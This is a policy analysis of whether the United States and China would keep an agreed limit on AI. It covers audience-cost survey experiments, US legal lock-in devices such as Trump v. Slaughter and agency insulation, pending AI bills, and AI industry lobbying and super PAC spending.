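The chance that a country abandons an AI limit also depends on how often power changes hands. Suppose an American president from a different party has a 10% chance of abandoning the limit, while a new Chinese leader has a 30% chance. The White House changed parties four times in the twenty years to 2026. With four such changes, the chance that the United States would abandon the limit at some point is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With one succession over the same period, China's chance would be 30%. The United States would then be slightly more likely to abandon the limit over twenty years, even though its risk at each handover was a third of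 China's.

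## Survey experiments on the price leaders pay for backing down

Researchers cannot tell from records of past crises how much a leader would have lost by breaking a promise, because leaders avoid making the promises that would hurt them most to break. Political scientists have tried to solve this with experiments about invented crises. They give many people a short story that differs in one randomly assigned detail, and ask whether each person approves of how the leader handled the crisis. Because chance decides who reads which version, a large gap in approval between the groups very probably comes from the changed detail, and the researchers use that gap as their measure of the audience cost.

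Most of these experiments test threats to use force, whereas a limit on AI is a promise to hold back. They also record what people think of an imaginary event moments after reading about it, which may differ from how they would vote a year later.

### Empty threats

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) introduced the standard design in a survey of just over 1,100 American adults. Respondents read about a country invading its neighbor. Some read that the US president said the US would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to send troops and then sent none. No Americans fight in either version, so the difference in disapproval between the two groups isolates the effect of the empty threat. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat. When the president had gone further before backing down, and American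 soldiers had died, the increase was 32 points.

Tomz found an audience cost whether the invader was strong or weak, and whether or not the invasion hurt American interests. It is less clear what people were punishing. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) questions whether the evidence supports the usual explanation, that voters want to protect the nation's reputation. They may instead think a president who makes a threat and drops it is incompetent. If so, a president who broke an AI agreement skillfully, with a convincing explanation prepared, might lose very little public support.

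### Broken promises to hold back

The experiment closest to an AI limit is in *Backing Out or Backing In?* by Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015). Earlier studies had treated a president's promise to stay out of a war as final, but presidents sometimes break such promises, as Woodrow Wilson did when he campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and then entered it. Levy and colleagues recruited 2,226 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, and divided them into six groups. Two groups also read that the president had changed course because of new information.

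| President's statement | President's action | Approval | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| Threatened to intervene | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened to intervene | Sent troops | 53% | – |
| Promised to stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Levy and colleagues measure the penalty for breaking one's word by comparing groups in which the president ended up doing the same thing. The penalty was 22 points (51 minus 29) for backing out of a threat and 12 points (53 minus 41, with an uncertainty interval of 4 to 19) for breaking a promise to stay out.

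An AI cap is a promise not to do something, so the 12 is the more relevant number, though it may be too low. The experiment's promise had no stated conditions, and Levy and colleagues suspect that many people took it to mean "for now", which would make a later reversal seem less inconsistent. A signed agreement with a numerical cap would be harder to read that way. But *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and found no penalty for breaking a promise to stay out, though it again found one for abandoning a threat. The evidence that Americans punish presidents for dropping a promise of restraint therefore rests on one experiment, whose result another team could not reproduce.

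People may also dislike the original commitment. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separate the penalty for inconsistency from the penalty for having threatened force, which they call a belligerence cost. The standard design mixes the two because it compares a president who threatens force and backs down with one who stays out and never makes a threat. Adding a group whose president carries out the threat helps to separate them. Kertzer and Brutger conclude that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the level of concern depends heavily on who supports the leader.

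The approval figures in the table allow the same comparison. Approval was 51% for staying out and 53% for threatening and following through, so the retreat, not the threat, seems to account for the whole fall to 29%. But an average can hide opposing reactions that cancel out. Doves tend to dislike the threat, hawks tend to dislike the retreat, and some hawks will have approved of the fighting.

An AI agreement would have its own version of the belligerence cost, because some Americans would object to promising China anything. They would punish the president for signing and approve of withdrawing. A president whose voters mostly felt this way could not credibly tell Beijing that withdrawing would be politically damaging.

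### Good excuses

In the groups that read about new information, the president said that fresh intelligence had shown which course was in the national interest, and that military experts agreed. This excuse removed almost all of the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out, leaving a gap of 2 points that could easily be chance. A president who abandoned a threat with the same excuse was 14 points more popular than one who had never made it. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found a similar pattern in 2012, when 39% approved of an excused retreat and 33% approved of staying out from the start, but that difference was not statistically significant.

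When Levy and colleagues tested the two parts of the excuse separately in a later survey, each reduced public disapproval of the leader for backing down, and the intelligence reduced it slightly more than the experts did. This is bad news for an AI agreement, because a president who wanted to leave one would almost certainly cite intelligence that China was cheating, and voters would have no way to check it. Even specialists cannot determine whether China secretly tested a nuclear weapon in 2020, as the United States alleges.

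If inspectors whom Americans trusted had just reported that China was complying, a president who left the agreement would have a weaker excuse and would probably suffer more political damage. Inspections might therefore make a president's promise more believable, as well as making cheating easier to catch. However, none of these experiments tested a president whose excuse was publicly contradicted.

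A leader also has to consider whether they would lose more approval by backing down or by following through. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, object that Tomz's experiment did not measure how much approval a president would lose by going to war. They used two large survey experiments to measure approval for every outcome of a crisis, including war. If voters believed that China was pulling ahead, a president might lose more approval by staying in an agreement to limit AI than by breaking it.

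### The same story in China

In 2014, Li and Chen gave 3,261 Chinese adults a version of Tomz's story in which the Chinese government replaced the US president (*Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, 2018). The sample came from an online panel, so it was younger, more urban and better educated than the Chinese population as a whole. An empty threat raised disapproval by 12 points, not far below the American figure.

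| What the government did before backing down | Rise in disapproval, US | Rise in disapproval, China |
|---|---|---|
| Made a threat | 16 | 12 |
| Displayed force | 16 | 7.5 |
| Used force, without casualties | 23 | 6.8 |
| Used force, with casualties | 32 | 13 |

In the United States, the public penalty for backing down grew as the crisis escalated, but in China it fell and then rose again. Li and Chen suggest that Chinese respondents gave their government some credit for using its military, even if it later backed down. The government's supporters hardly changed their views, and most of the new disapproval came from people who would otherwise have been neutral.

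Li and Chen worried that the story suited Americans better, since China has a long-standing policy of not intervening abroad. In May 2015 they gave another 2,114 people a story about a UN peacekeeping mission. Compared with staying out, promising troops and sending none raised disapproval by about 7 points, and sending troops but withdrawing them midway raised it by 10. Keeping the promise made no detectable difference to approval. Of the people who disapproved of a broken promise and gave a usable reason, 62% mentioned China's international reputation.

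This is useful evidence that Chinese citizens care about promises as well as threats. But the survey asked about a promise to the United Nations to help, and citizens might feel differently about a promise to the United States to hold back China's own technology. When Li and Chen asked all participants whether countries must honor their commitments, 78% said they must and 17% said it depended. One person said that the United States breaks its commitments and is still powerful.

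Chinese leaders also have ways to make a retreat acceptable. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested several in a 2015 survey experiment about an imaginary conflict with Japan. Leaders could back down more easily if they threatened economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation, accepted UN mediation, or stressed what a war would cost the economy. Military threats from the United States could make the public more hostile to a concession.

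Some of these arguments would help a Chinese leader sell an AI limit at home. The leader could present restraint as what a peaceful country does, or as a way to protect the economy from a dangerous technology. That might be harder if American negotiators tried to force the limit on China, though Quek and Johnston tested military threats, not economic pressure such as chip controls. But a leader who can persuade the public to accept a concession can probably also persuade it to abandon an agreement.

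The wording of a commitment also matters. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) describes two experiments about China's territorial and maritime disputes. People disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, meaning threats too vague to commit the government to anything. If promises work the same way, neither Xi nor an American president would lose public approval by ignoring a joint statement about keeping AI safe, but they might by ignoring a published cap.

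### What Chinese respondents can know and say

Some people in China may hide their disapproval from a pollster. Li and Chen think this was a minor problem, since 41% of those who read the invasion story disapproved of what the government did. An invented foreign crisis is also a safer subject than the Party's record at home.

If some respondents hid their views, the true audience cost is probably larger than the measured one. Suppose an empty threat raises real disapproval from 30% to 50%, and a quarter of those who disapprove conceal it. The survey will record a rise from 22.5% to 37.5%, or 15 points instead of 20. Weiss and Dafoe also examined whether self-censorship had weakened the effects in their data.

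State control of information is a more serious problem, because it can make the real penalty smaller than the measured one. Everyone in an experiment is told that the government broke its word. In practice, the Party could keep the breach out of the news or blame the Americans for cheating first. If only a tenth of citizens learned of it, a 9-point penalty among them would amount to less than 1 point nationally. An American president could also hide a breach inside a classified program, but journalists would be freer to report it if somebody leaked it.

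Disapproval also has to reach the leaders. In the first round of Li and Chen's survey, in 2014, about half of those who disapproved said they would forward relevant posts online, 23% said they would write their own, and 24% said they would do nothing. The Party has since tightened its control of online speech. Backing down hurt the leader less among Party members (about 6 points) than among other people (about 11). Li and Chen think this casts doubt on the idea that insiders hold the leader to account. Their doubt is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak because the Party has about 100 million members and only a few of them could help to remove Xi.

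Beijing can still use public anger as a signal. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that because anti-foreign protests are risky and hard to suppress, a government that allows them shows foreigners that it would struggle to back down. Foreigners may suspect that the government is only pretending to be constrained. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* points out that the Party often tells other governments that nationalism limits its room to compromise, even though it has extensive means of controlling opinion.

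Public threats and displays of nationalist anger seem to work as signals of resolve, at least in part. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports a survey of experts in the Indo-Pacific who considered a hypothetical crisis before and after Beijing issued a public threat, led a wave of online outrage and permitted demonstrations. Afterward they thought China more likely to use force and less likely to back down, but the policies they favored in response generally went against Beijing's interests. This kind of signal would be hard to adapt to AI, because the crowds that protest against Japan seem unlikely to protest to make their own government respect a limit on computation.

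### People who already have an opinion

Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) asked Americans about trade, where a broken promise creates winners and losers at home, as it would with AI. Some respondents learned that a restriction on imports would violate an international agreement. The violation mattered mainly to people without firm views on trade. Committed protectionists liked the restriction and committed free traders disliked it, whether or not it broke an agreement.

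If the same pattern held for AI, an agreement would be least useful where opinion was most settled. If a fifth of the public had no firm view and a broken promise cut approval by 20 points among them alone, overall approval would fall by only 4 points. That share of the public would probably shrink if the parties took opposite positions on AI.

Firm opinions in favor of an agreement could still protect it. A president who lifted a popular limit would lose support because people wanted the limit, even if they didn't care about the promise. That would serve Beijing just as well while the limit stayed popular.

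Americans lean toward caution on AI. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development. But in the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both safety rules and an American lead, and an agreement that limited that lead would force them to choose.

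In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population. The survey is weak evidence of how people would view an agreement to limit AI, because someone who likes a translation app may also want strict limits on the most powerful models.

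Many people who agree that AI is moving too fast would not punish a president for leaving a pact. If, to use invented fractions, half of the 64% support an agreement with China, half of those blame the president rather than China when it collapses, and a quarter of those would change their vote because of it, only 4% of the public is left. Some of them would never have voted for that president anyway, and the exit might win over other voters. Four percent can decide a close election, but a Chinese negotiator would be unwise to count on it to keep a president in the pact.

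### An experiment on AI itself

A useful experiment would begin by describing an American president who is deciding whether to let companies train models above a certain size. Half the respondents would read that the president had earlier agreed with China not to allow this, and the other half would read of no agreement. The approval figures here are made up.

| | Allows the training | Forbids it |
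|---|---|---|
| Agreement with China | 35% | 55% |
| No agreement | 45% | 50% |

Breaking the promise loses the president 10 points, the difference between the two figures in the column for allowing the training. But a president who has already signed is choosing between 35% for allowing it and 55% for complying, so complying gains 20 points. An experiment that measured only the 10-point gap would understate how much public opinion protected the agreement. If voters came to dislike the limit, the same experiment could overstate that protection.

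The researchers could then vary the reason for leaving, such as secret intelligence that China had cheated, a public finding by inspectors, or the argument that the models had become safe. They should also compare a secret breach with a lawful exit on twelve months' notice, which many voters might not regard as breaking a promise. They should vary the president's party too, because the distrust of doves that makes arms treaties politically harder to ratify may also affect which presidents can leave one without losing much public support.

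A survey experiment could resemble an election more closely if researchers asked people to choose between candidates who differed on AI, taxes and several other issues, then repeated the question a few weeks later. Respondents would then consider a candidate's broken AI promise alongside other issues they care about.

The Chinese version should vary what people read, with some seeing an official denial alongside a foreign report of the breach. It could also use a list experiment, so that no respondent has to admit to criticizing the government. Each person in one group sees four harmless statements and says only how many they agree with. Another group does the same with those four plus "the government was wrong to break the agreement". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% agree with the added statement.

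This design would need a large sample. With about 370 people in each group, as in the study by Levy and colleagues, the margin of error on a gap is roughly 7 points either way, so a real 5-point gap could easily go undetected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, researchers would need about 1,570 people per group, or nearly 6,300 for the four groups in the table. Testing excuses would require additional groups.

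## Laws and independent agencies that bind later US governments

Public opinion may not stop a president from abandoning an AI limit, especially if the president has a good excuse. Congress could instead try lock-in, which is any device that makes a policy difficult or slow for a later government to undo. American lawmakers have tried many kinds, but few have worked as well as their designers hoped, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court largely removed one of the most important.

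### Why no Congress can bind the next

Every Congress has the same constitutional power to make laws, so each can repeal what earlier ones passed. Inside the United States, a new law can even override a treaty. An 1880 treaty with China allowed Chinese laborers already living in the United States to leave and come back. In 1888 Congress barred them from returning, even if they held certificates of return from the US government. One of them, Chae Chan Ping, was at sea when the law passed. The Supreme Court accepted that the law contradicted the treaty but upheld it, because American courts follow whichever of the two came later.

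Repeal is still difficult because a bill has to pass both the House and the Senate, where opponents can usually insist on 60 votes, and the president can veto it. Forty-one senators could therefore protect an AI limit from most attempts at repeal. But the Senate could abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, and budget bills are already exempt from it.

A president can also leave a law in place and stop enforcing it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending that order for about a year while he arranged a sale. Courts seldom order the government to prosecute anyone, so a cap on AI training could remain law and have no effect.

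### Why politicians insulate agencies

An insulated agency is a regulator whose leaders, budget or rules are shielded from the sitting president. The political scientist Terry Moe argues in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that groups in power give up some control over an agency because they know their opponents will eventually replace them and could use it for other purposes. They therefore impose detailed procedures and deadlines on it, even if this makes it worse at its job. They often also need votes from their opponents, who may want the agency to fail and demand changes that will hamper it further.

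Murray Horn, a former head of New Zealand's Treasury, puts more weight on durability in *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995), because supporters will do less for a politician whose laws may not last. If each new Congress has a 20% chance of repealing a law, the law will last ten years on average. If insulating officials from politicians cuts that chance to 5%, the average rises to forty years. But insulated officials may pursue their own goals, so lawmakers have to decide whether they fear those officials or future politicians more.

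The FRONTIER Act, an AI bill before Congress, has some of the weaknesses Moe describes. Its July 2026 text gave a new regulator 180 days to write several major sets of rules but authorized no money for an office, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An earlier draft had authorized $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The missing funding could equally reflect hasty drafting or opponents' desire for a weak regulator.

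### What Trump v. Slaughter left standing

For ninety years, the standard way to insulate a regulator was to put it under a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), but overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

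The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists what the Court counts as executive power: issuing rules that bind private parties, deciding cases within the agency, and suing in federal court for the United States. An AI regulator would need at least one of these powers to enforce a cap.

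The Court did not decide whether presidents can dismiss judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court, or junior officers whom an agency head appoints. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it ruled for a governor of the Federal Reserve whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. On either reading, a new AI regulator could hardly claim a similar history.

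Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions but may not "foist those agencies upon the President", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Congress could therefore still have its own auditors check whether the president was enforcing an AI limit. The director of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, serves a 15-year term. The office could not punish companies, but its public reports would make it harder for a president to quietly stop enforcing a limit.

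Congress can also set rules for how a commission makes decisions. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes to raise a training cap. If the president fires the two members from the other party, the remaining three cannot raise it. The president cannot fill seats on such a commission with temporary officials, so the cap stays where it was if the Senate refuses to confirm replacements.

The same rule would do harm if the commission had to vote before it could stop a dangerous model, because the firings would leave it with too few members to vote. The National Labor Relations Board, which hears disputes between workers and employers, had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of them that January. Voting rules therefore protect an AI limit only if the limit applies until the commission votes to lift it. They can also make an agency very slow.

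Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion that Congress will struggle to take back powers it has given agencies, because a president would probably veto the attempt. An AI regulator's powers might therefore last a long time, even if presidents chose regulators who never used them.

### Money, rules and lawsuits

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, began with more protection from political control than almost any other regulator. In 2010 Congress gave its director a five-year term and protection from removal, and let the bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress every year. The Supreme Court struck down the removal protection in 2020 but upheld the funding in 2024. In February 2025 Trump's acting director told staff to stop most of their work and declined to request the next payment. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau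 could draw by almost half, in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

The bureau's fixed term and independent funding were of little use once the president could choose a director who opposed its work. Independent funding would still help an AI regulator that had a supportive president and a hostile Congress.

Formal rules are harder to reverse than budgets. An agency that wants to withdraw a rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its reasons, which often takes a year or more. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because officials had not adequately justified the repeal.

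*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a forty-year practice in which judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. This will make it easier for companies to defeat an AI rule based on a stretched reading of an old law, but harder for a later administration to loosen a rule by reinterpreting the law behind it.

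Internet regulation illustrates both effects. The Federal Communications Commission required internet providers to treat all traffic equally in 2015, dropped the requirement in 2017 and restored it in 2024, relying on different readings of the same law. In January 2025 an appeals court applied *Loper Bright* and ruled that the law did not allow the requirement, which ended both the reversals and the rule. Congress could make an AI cap less vulnerable to a similar ruling by writing the cap into law or by clearly authorizing a regulator to set one.

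New rules are easier to undo. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can, by simple majority and with the president's signature, cancel rules that agencies issued in the last months of the previous Congress. The agency then cannot issue substantially the same rule unless a new law allows it.

Private lawsuits do not depend on the president's cooperation. If an AI system helped someone break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the developer whoever was president. But federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete harm, and nobody could easily show that a training run had injured them by exceeding a legal cap. A right to sue would therefore make companies more careful about accidents without doing much to enforce the cap.

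### The law on leaving NATO

In December 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also prohibited spending money on a withdrawal. The main sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who later became Trump's secretary of state. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI agreement.

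A president might ignore a law meant to bind later governments. Congress required 120 days' notice before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, but Trump's officials skipped the notice in 2020, and Justice Department lawyers argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. A court might refuse to hear a challenge, as courts have done when members of Congress sued over withdrawals from other treaties.

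The legal case for the NATO law is stronger than Goldwater and his colleagues' case against Carter over the Taiwan treaty, because Congress as a whole has now taken a position. That might persuade a court to decide the dispute, though not necessarily in Congress's favor. Even if Congress won, the law would only prevent formal withdrawal. A president could stay in NATO and refuse to send troops, and could similarly stay in an AI agreement and neglect to enforce it.

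### An arms control agency that Congress closed

David Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62% of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by the end of that period. Agencies were more likely to close when their political opponents gained power. In a 2004 article, he found that agencies more insulated from the president lasted longer. Insulation may not explain all of that difference, since popular agencies may be both better protected and harder to close. The Supreme Court has since removed some of this protection.

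The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency is the closest parallel to an agency for AI limits. Congress created it in 1961 so that someone with direct access to the president would argue for arms control. The Senate confirmed its directors, but the president could dismiss them at any time. After Senator Henry Jackson blamed the agency for conceding too much in the first strategic arms agreements, the Nixon administration cut its budget by about a third in 1973 and replaced most of its senior officials. Ronald Reagan fired its director in 1983.

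Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to close the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In April 1997, days before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention, President Clinton agreed to merge the agency into the State Department. Helms still opposed the convention, but he let it come to a vote. The agency's closure, on April 1, 1999, was one of the concessions made to get the treaty through the Senate.

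Some requirements of the 1961 law outlasted the agency. The president still needs a treaty or legislation to accept militarily significant limits on American armaments. The State Department took over the yearly report on whether other countries are keeping their arms control promises, a requirement Congress had added to the law. These requirements may have survived because they cost little and serve Congress's interests. An AI law could include similar reporting requirements, which would probably outlast the regulator that first carried them out.

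### Presidential orders and state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. The Biden administration had also set up the US AI Safety Institute to test models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus toward national security and American competitiveness.

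Trump's policy later changed almost as quickly. By its own terms, his order of early June 2026 did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Within two weeks the Commerce Department had intervened under its export control powers, according to the Center for American Progress. The liberal think tank calls the administration's measures since April a de facto licensing system. In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The next president could drop most of these measures on the first day in office.

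No president can revoke a state law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have similar measures. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Congress could override (preempt) these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Preemption returned in the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, whose wording could have displaced all three states' rules for frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write those states' rules into federal law and then preempt the states. Chip Roy, a conservative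 Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. By December, none of the three main bills in Congress would have overridden stronger state laws.

California voters can also bind later legislatures through ballot initiatives, which do not exist at the federal level. The legislature cannot repeal a law passed this way without voters' approval unless the initiative allows it. An AI safety initiative could therefore outlast several governors, though Congress could still preempt it. States cannot make treaties with China or regulate the Pentagon, and their current AI laws mainly require companies to disclose risks, not to stop training.

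### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several federal limits on AI, none of which is law. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, independent organizations would check developers' safety work, but the government would set no binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require approval for new models.

The SAFE AI Act is a bipartisan draft from three House members. Its sponsors want civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. As Hashim and colleagues explain, it would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

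The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs, and pause advanced AI development, Reason magazine reported in November 2026. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect the Sanders-Casar bill to advance.

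Congress could repeal any of these laws, but the debate and votes would be public and would usually take months. The table shows how each limit might weaken without a repeal. The last three columns are estimates based on how such powers usually work.

| Bill | Main limit | Who could loosen it | How fast | What Beijing could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Outside checks; power to block dangerous models | Commerce secretary, by blocking nothing | At once | Very little |
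| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Regulator, by approving everything | One model at a time | New models, but perhaps not why the regulator approved them |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards; limits on capability growth | CAISI, by relaxing the limits | Days for an order, about a year for a formal rule | Formal rules, but perhaps not orders to one company |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban written into the law | Prosecutors, by bringing no cases | At once | A lack of prosecutions, which could also mean compliance |

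The ban would be the hardest to loosen openly, because Congress would have written it into the law. The MONITOR Act would usefully keep a model unreleased if the regulator ignored it, but would not stop a company from training the model or using it internally. The SAFE AI Act would be the best basis for an agreement with China, because CAISI could adjust the Act's limits to match the agreement and evaluators inside the companies could check compliance. But a later president could use the same flexibility to relax the limits.

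All three main bills put their regulator in the Commerce Department, so the regulator's head would answer to the president even without the *Slaughter* ruling. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary appoint that head without Senate confirmation, one of the few ways Congress can still influence who runs an agency.

Timing is another problem for the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, two months before a presidential election. A new Congress in 2029 could, by simple majority, cancel any rules issued in the last months of the presidential term.

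Beijing would have plenty of warning of a repeal or a formal rule change, and could slow its own compliance in response, but it would have much less warning if officials stopped enforcing a limit. Congress could help Beijing detect this sooner by making the regulator publish its current limits, approvals and refusals every month. If a president stopped the reports, Beijing would notice their absence.

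### When lock-in preserves a mistake

Critics of lock-in argue that Congress knows too little about AI to set rules for years ahead. Food safety law offers a good example. In 1958 Congress banned, in any amount, any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Chemists later learned to detect pesticide traces so small that they posed almost no risk, but the ban still applied to some of them. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996.

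AI is changing much faster than food chemistry did. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. MIRI cites a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold after three years with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Many dangerous models would then fall outside the law, and the regulator could not bring them under it because the Act let it raise the threshold but not lower it.

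A weak law can also use up the political will for a better one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, warned that a draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could forestall stronger rules in this way. Hashim may be right, although Congress sometimes strengthens a weak law once an agency exists to enforce it.

These objections are strong against fixing a technical threshold in law, but weaker against a law that lets a regulator tighten a limit immediately and loosen it only after a public delay of, say, two years. The regulator could quickly correct a limit that was too loose. A limit that was too strict would take longer to fix and might hold up useful medicines or other research. Congress could pass an emergency exception for such cases, though a president could abuse it.

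## What US AI companies spend, promise and stand to lose

The companies that would have to obey these bills will partly determine whether Congress passes any of them and whether a later Congress keeps what passed. They have plenty of money to spend in Washington, but they disagree about what they want, and in 2026 some of their leaders asked the government to help slow them down.

### Lobbying

US law requires companies to report every quarter what they spend lobbying the federal government. Meta spent $26.3 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026).

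| Company | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $6.0 million |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | $3.0 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.3 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $2.0 million |
| OpenAI | – | $1.2 million |

The 2026 figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for six of these companies, more than one for every two members of Congress. Four years earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists. Spending by AI companies jumped again in the third quarter, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

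These reports give a company's total spending and a list of subjects, but not how much it spent on each subject or which side it took. Meta, for example, was also seeking immunity from child safety lawsuits, so its total is a poor guide to its AI spending. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) looked only at AI-related work and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for it in 2025.

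The companies also lobby for different things. In the second quarter, Anthropic lobbied on subjects including AI safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A company can want strict rules at home and still want to keep advanced chips out of China, so a company that lobbies for regulation is not necessarily lobbying for an agreement with China.

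### The super PACs

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The network had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

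Public First, its main rival, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the group $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

Meta has focused on state politics and set up its own super PACs there in 2025. By August 2026, more than $20 million of AI industry money, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to state races, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

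AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. The table shows some of the races where they spent the most or the outcome was in doubt.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: more than $4 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
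| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

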